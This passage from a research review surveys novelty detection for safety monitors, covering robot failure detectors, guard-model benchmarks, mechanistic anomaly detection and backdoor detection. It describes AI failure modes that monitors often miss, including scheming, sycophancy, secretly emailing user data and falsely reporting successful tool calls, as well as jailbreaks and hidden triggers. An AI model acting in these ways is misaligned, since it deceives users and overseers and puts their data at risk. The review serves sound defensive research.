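| X-VLA, simulation | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The distance predicted failure far better than chance in all four settings. Its figures were lower for π0.5 partly because that model failed less often. Action consistency did better on average and needs no hidden states. However, the distance tends to flag failures earlier, and it can catch a robot that smoothly repeats the same unsuccessful attempt, which action consistency can miss because the robot's successive plans agree.

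A real robot also needs a threshold, and the results were much less stable when Seligmann and colleagues set one for each task from 20 successful runs. In the toy kitchen task, the distance then detected every failure with X-VLA but only about 1% with π0.5. A single odd run among the 20 can push the threshold above the distances of nearly all failures.

### New situations or moved objects

About 30 of the 80 or so real runs in a typical task used a changed setup. The researchers moved the blocks and cups beyond their usual positions, changed colours, added extra objects, or replaced the carrot in the toy kitchen with something else. Most of these changes put familiar things in new arrangements or colours. Replacing the carrot is the clearest case of new content, but the researchers don't report its results separately.

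The measure also counts failures rather than new situations. If the distance rises because a cup is in a strange place but the robot succeeds anyway, the alarm is scored as false. A correct alarm may also have little to do with the original setup. A knocked-over block is unlike the demonstrations, so the distance may rise only after something has started to go wrong. Such an alarm is still useful for stopping the robot, but it isn't evidence that the model recognised an unfamiliar task at the start.

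Some failures produce internal representations that look normal. Seligmann and colleagues warn that VLA-FAIL can miss cases where a robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction. In one task, the robot must put either a yellow or a lilac cup into a toy mixer. If it picks the wrong one, the scene and movements may closely resemble demonstrations in which that cup was the right choice.

### Predicting the next frame of a video

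A *world model* predicts what will happen next, so its errors may also be a sign of novelty. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) used one to check a robot's video of pressure gauges in an office and an industrial site. NVIDIA's pretrained Cosmos tokenizer turned each frame into a hidden state, and a small network learned to predict the next hidden state from the current one.

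They trained one such network on 14 videos in which the robot got a clear view of the gauge, and a second on 14 videos of known failures, such as a blocked view or a bad angle. They set each network's threshold using further videos of the kind it was trained on. The system called a new video novel if its scores exceeded both thresholds. The table gives the percentage of videos that each of several scores classified correctly, with each threshold set at the 90th percentile of its calibration scores.

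| Score | Novel | Known failure | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Error in the predicted hidden state | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Straight-line distance | 55% | 81% | 40% |
| Error in the reconstructed picture | 49% | 49% | 40% |

Mahalanobis distance caught all 53 novel videos, but Ho and colleagues don't recommend it. They found that the covariance matrix was unstable with so many dimensions, so the distance overfitted the calibration videos and could reject a successful video that merely looked different. When they stabilised the matrix, the distance no longer separated familiar from novel videos well.

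The figures in the other two columns are also poor evidence of how often Mahalanobis distance would accept new, ordinary videos. With thresholds at the 95th and 100th percentiles, it scored exactly 95% and 100% on both successes and known failures. A percentile threshold produces such figures almost automatically on the videos used to set it. The test sets contained 45 successes and 37 known failures, and 90% of either number is not a whole number of videos.

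Its timing also suggests that it may have reacted to something visible from the first frame, such as the lighting or the site, rather than to how well the robot could see the gauge. On successful videos, which lasted about ten seconds, it reached its decision nine seconds before a human observer did.

The reconstruction error failed for a different reason. Cosmos's broad pretraining had taught it to reproduce many kinds of video, so it could reproduce a bad view of a gauge about as well as a good one. A narrower model might have shown a larger error on the bad view. The error in the predicted hidden state worked better, and Ho and colleagues chose it for their robot.

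All the novel videos showed shadows, glare, blur or poor lighting. The gauges and the task were the same, so only the appearance changed, but the change mattered because it prevented a reading. The study doesn't show how a leak, a fire or an unknown type of instrument would affect the scores.

### Acting on the alarm

A robot has to do something after an alarm, whereas an image classifier can pass the picture to a person and wait. Ho and colleagues gave their robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, a different response for each result. After a success, it waited for the next command. After a known failure, it noted the gauge and returned once it had surveyed the others. If the video was novel because the gauge was distant and blurry, the camera zoomed in and the system tried again. Each classification took about three minutes, mostly because the models ran on a remote computer. That delay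 is acceptable for inspecting a gauge but too long for controlling a moving arm.

VLA-FAIL adds only 1–3 milliseconds to each plan, which is fast enough for a robot arm. Seligmann and colleagues suggest that after an alarm, a person could take over or the robot could switch to a safe fallback. They caution that the detector offers no formal guarantee and should not be the only protection for people nearby.

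Zooming in works because the designers expected blur. The novelty score doesn't show whether the problem is blur, glare or an object the robot has never handled, and each calls for a different action. A robot can stop when nobody has planned for the situation, but the task was still possible in every changed setup that Seligmann and colleagues used, so a robot that stopped at each unfamiliar scene would have failed tasks it could have completed.

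## Detecting safety failures that no one trained for

Companies that deploy language models often add a *guard model*, a second language model fine-tuned to classify each conversation as safe or unsafe. Developers can train it only on failures they know about, so it may classify a new kind of failure as safe. A novelty detector might catch such failures by flagging conversations unlike the guard model's training data. Detecting these conversations from hidden states is harder than detecting an unfamiliar name or image, because every word in them may be ordinary.

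### Seven failures held back from training

Existing guard models have trained on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a restricted dataset and holding back seven known kinds of failure for testing. They named the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. Its guard models learn from 85,164 labelled conversations, in which a language model answered user prompts with varying degrees of harmful intent. The held-out failures are:

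- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, for example with a simple cipher.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant hides the fact that a function call failed or that the function doesn't exist.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly does something extra. In one example, the user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant also emails the user's data to an outsider.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes a program that is open to attack.
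- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without being noticed.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling replies:** the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour.

In the last three sets, the prompts resemble those in the training data and only the replies are new.

To check whether the failures had leaked into the guard models' training data, Feng and colleagues had a language model judge whether sampled conversations showed each kind of failure. It found the relevant failure in 93–100% of test conversations. In the training data, it found six of the seven kinds in at most 2.9% of conversations, and the researchers attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the judge. It found the seventh kind, controlling replies, in 7.8%, so that test set may be less novel than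 the others. The test conversations also overlapped with the training data in length and reading level, so a detector could not succeed by measuring length alone.

### What the detectors caught

Feng and colleagues added a novelty score to the guard model's score:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_novelty(x)

They chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce the share of familiar failures caught, so choosing it required no examples of the new ones. One novelty score was the Mahalanobis distance from safe training conversations, computed from the guard model's last hidden state. The other was perplexity under a language model trained on the same safe conversations. The table gives the percentage of failures that monitors based on Gemma 2 9B caught, with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

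| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling replies | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
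| Familiar failures | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |

With both detectors, average recall (the share of failures caught) rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, or from 39% to 45% in the paper's abstract. These averages include the familiar failures. On the seven new kinds alone, recall rose from 31% to 39%.

Adding both detectors to a guard model based on Qwen2.5 1.5B raised its average recall from 29.3% to 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard model about 20 times larger. With Gemma 2 27B, however, the two detectors together added only 0.4 percentage points, although Feng and colleagues suspect that they had trained this model with unsuitable settings. With Gemma 2 9B, the gain fell to 1.8 points when they allowed false alarms on only 0.5% of safe conversations. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one, because its members nearly always agreed.

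On any of the six base models, no method caught more than 5.3% of the function-call deceptions involving missing tools, 14.7% of those involving hidden tool calls, or 3.7% of the insecure code. The detectors therefore nearly always missed the false report of a successful function call, which is Feng and colleagues' leading example.

Safety probes also have trouble with new kinds of failure. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes to detect deception, which were nearly perfect on familiar data. On one new collection, four of the five still had an AUROC above 0.95, but on a second, the best reached only 0.706. The paper suggests this is because the instructions reveal whether the assistant is being deceptive in the training data and the first collection, whereas only the content of its answers does in the second.

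### Where the distance helps

To see why the Mahalanobis distance helped more with some failures than others, Feng and colleagues plotted the hidden states of their Qwen2.5-32B guard model along their main directions of variation. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell along the same line, while the function-call deceptions and insecure code lay far from it. They conclude that the Mahalanobis distance helps most with failures far from the line.

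That is true only of relative gains, which are infinite if the guard model catches nothing on its own. In percentage points, the gains were small for insecure code (from 0% to 3.2%) and missing tools (from 0.6% to 3.6%), but much larger for jailbreaks (from 32.0% to 54.2%) and scheming (from 24.8% to 43.4%). A failure can stand out in a plot and still not score above 99% of safe conversations, especially if the guard model confidently rates it as safe, which lowers the combined score.

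Feng and colleagues suggest that many new failures look familiar because the guard model has lost distinctions that its training did not require. This is plausible for a classifier with only two labels. But distances computed from the original pretrained model were less useful, raising average recall only from 38.8% to 39.4%, so safety training made the distance more informative even if it also removed some distinctions. This may be because the reference data contain only safe conversations, so anything the guard model represents as unsafe is also far from them. In that case, the distance partly reflects the guard model's judgement of safety rather than novelty.

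Perplexity has a different weakness because it averages over all the tokens in a conversation. A sycophantic reply contains many unusual words of praise, which raise the average, but a false report of success contains few improbable tokens, and the rest of the conversation dilutes them.

### New to the monitor but not to the pretrained model

Like the failed function call, the other held-out failures are new only relative to the monitors' safety training. Feng and colleagues argue that the test is still realistic, because models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly after pretraining. That is a good reason to use MOOD to compare monitors, but the benchmark can't show how hidden states respond to a situation that is also absent from pretraining. Such a situation might be harder to detect because the model has learned no features for it, or easier because more about it is strange.

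A developer could also train the guard model on more kinds of failure and hope that it generalises. Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on six of the seven kinds each time and tested it on the remaining one. It caught 82% of scheming, 41% of hidden tool calls and 31% of missing-tool deceptions, far more than the novelty detectors did. But it caught 61% of jailbreaks, below the 70% caught with both detectors, and only 2% of insecure code.

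Some of the improvement comes from similarity between the test sets, two of which involve function calls. To account for this, Feng and colleagues trained six guard models, each on one additional kind of failure, and counted how many test failures at least one of them caught. The single model trained on all six kinds did clearly better on scheming and hidden tool calls, but about the same or worse on most others. They conclude that varied training helps with only some failures. This comparison probably understates the benefit of varied training, because each of the six models can flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so together they may raise up to six times as many false alarms as the single model.

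A few examples of a failure can make it much easier to detect, but there are none to use when no one has foreseen the failure. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a variant of the Mahalanobis distance to separate harmful prompts from helpful ones. With a 52-billion-parameter model and no harmful examples, the AUROC was about 0.85. Ten harmful examples raised it to 0.94, and with the same ten, even a 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86.

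### Unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs

A monitor could look for unusual computation instead of unusual conversations. *Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed in 2022, aims to do this. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Normally, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. The detector should flag this difference even if nobody can say what the new reason is.

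This definition classifies an input by how the model handles it, so an ordinary input can be anomalous and a strange one can be normal. The approach therefore fits cases such as the false report of success, where the wording is familiar but the model may be doing something new. However, the "reason" for an output is hard to define and find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that sparse autoencoders and similar methods identify which latents are active, not which mechanisms are at work. Most experiments have therefore used ordinary outlier scores on hidden states.

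Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested such scores at EleutherAI, a research group. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" or one of 15 similar names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained "Bob" or one of 15 others. They then fitted detectors to the models' internal states on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The detectors had to tell Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones on hard questions with 12 other names from each group. The table gives the AUROC for four of the tasks, averaged over the detectors.

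| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Detection was good for arithmetic in both models but otherwise depended on the task and the model. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 over all tasks with Mistral and 0.741 with Llama. Llama had learned the faulty rules for populations and sentiment, so a lack of anomalous behaviour doesn't fully explain the poor results on those tasks. But the population task was flawed because the correct answers were almost completely reversed between the easy and hard questions, which made even normal test prompts differ from the reference data.

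More sophisticated detectors mostly made the same mistakes. Across tasks and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.99 with those of a detector that counted newly active SAE latents. The results of detectors that estimated how much each part of the model affected the answer correlated less, at 0.60, but combining the two kinds of information did not improve the average result.

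It is also unclear whether the detectors responded to the faulty reasoning or to the names. Detection was better on most tasks in an earlier version of the test that had only one name on each side, so some of that success probably came from recognising "Alice". Even with more names, the Mahalanobis distance worked slightly better in Mistral when the faulty rule and the correct method gave the same answer (0.828) than when they gave different answers (0.790). An ideal mechanistic detector would also succeed when the answers agree, but so would a detector that only recognised Bob-like names.

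A newer method compares two models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, fine-tuned a trusted model to reproduce a suspect model's hidden states on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then measured the remaining difference on other prompts:

r(x) = Σ over layers of ‖h_trusted(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

The difference should be large where the suspect model does something the ordinary prompts never triggered. In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. On an angle-based version of the score, prompts that triggered this behaviour scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, compared with 6 for prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter. All eight models with deliberately hidden behaviour of this kind gave a clear signal. The signal for political censorship in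 a publicly released DeepSeek model was much weaker, at 0.85 standard deviations. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that deliberately trained behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, and that a clean result doesn't prove a model is safe.

### Novelty alarms and safety alarms

A perfect novelty detector would still be an imperfect safety monitor. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the set of inputs that an ideal safety monitor should accept as

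{ x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the correct one. A novelty detector instead accepts inputs from the same source as the training data. In their example, a network correctly labelled 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones. Suppose a perfect novelty detector receives 1,000 of each. It flags all the brightened pictures, 804 of which the network labels correctly, and accepts all the ordinary ones, including the 63 that the network gets wrong.

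Both kinds of mistake occur in MOOD. The monitor with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations, which are novel but safe, while the guard model alone flagged none. Insecure code is unsafe, but its hidden states were seldom far enough from those of safe conversations to raise an alarm. On some toxicity data, distances even ranked inputs in the wrong order. Confidence probes would not solve this problem, since an assistant that secretly emails a user's data may still answer the question correctly.

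The combined score in MOOD does not show whether a conversation was flagged as unsafe or as unusual. A developer could keep the two scores separate, block conversations that the guard model rates as unsafe, and send those that are only unusual to a reviewer.

### Acting on an alarm

The simplest response to an unusual input is to refuse it. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a detector that does this before the model writes anything. It uses 200 normal examples to learn how hidden states usually change from layer to layer, and returns a safe fallback message if the changes are unusual. It caught 92–100% of one type of jailbreak and all of the text instructions attackers had hidden in emails or questions about code. But in tests on models with hidden triggers, it also blocked 12–16% of harmless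 inputs, on average.

Logging conversations for review burdens users less but takes staff time. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 contain a new kind of failure. At MOOD's false alarm rate of 1%, reviewers would receive about 10,000 normal conversations. With both detectors, which together have a recall of 39%, they would also receive 39 of the failures, or one for about every 260 conversations they read. With the guard model alone, they would find one in about 320.

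These figures assume that normal traffic resembles the reference data. If 10,000 of the normal conversations were in Swahili, the monitor with the Mahalanobis distance would flag about 9,800 of them, nearly doubling the reviewers' work. If it blocked flagged conversations instead of logging them, almost everyone who wrote in Swahili would be refused. The monitor with perplexity alone flagged only 10.9% of the Swahili conversations. Its recall on the seven new failures was 36%, close to the 39% with both detectors.

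Reviewers can reduce such alarms by adding harmless conversations to the reference data. After Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili examples, the false alarm rate fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on the original test sets stayed at 44.8%. However, MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so this result doesn't show whether the monitor would still catch failures in Swahili. Adding harmless examples in a new language may also make a detector miss harmful conversations in that language.

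An agent can also ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent can learn the wrong goal if the coin is always in the same place during training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent asked an expert what to do whenever its action probabilities showed unusual uncertainty. This improved its performance even when it asked rarely, but it often began to ask only after it had made a mistake. Late alarms are more harmful where mistakes are irreversible. ARC proposes to shut down a model after an alarm and retrain it on the flagged case, but acknowledges that this may not be enough if the shutdown itself could cause a catastrophe or if nobody can judge what the model should have done.
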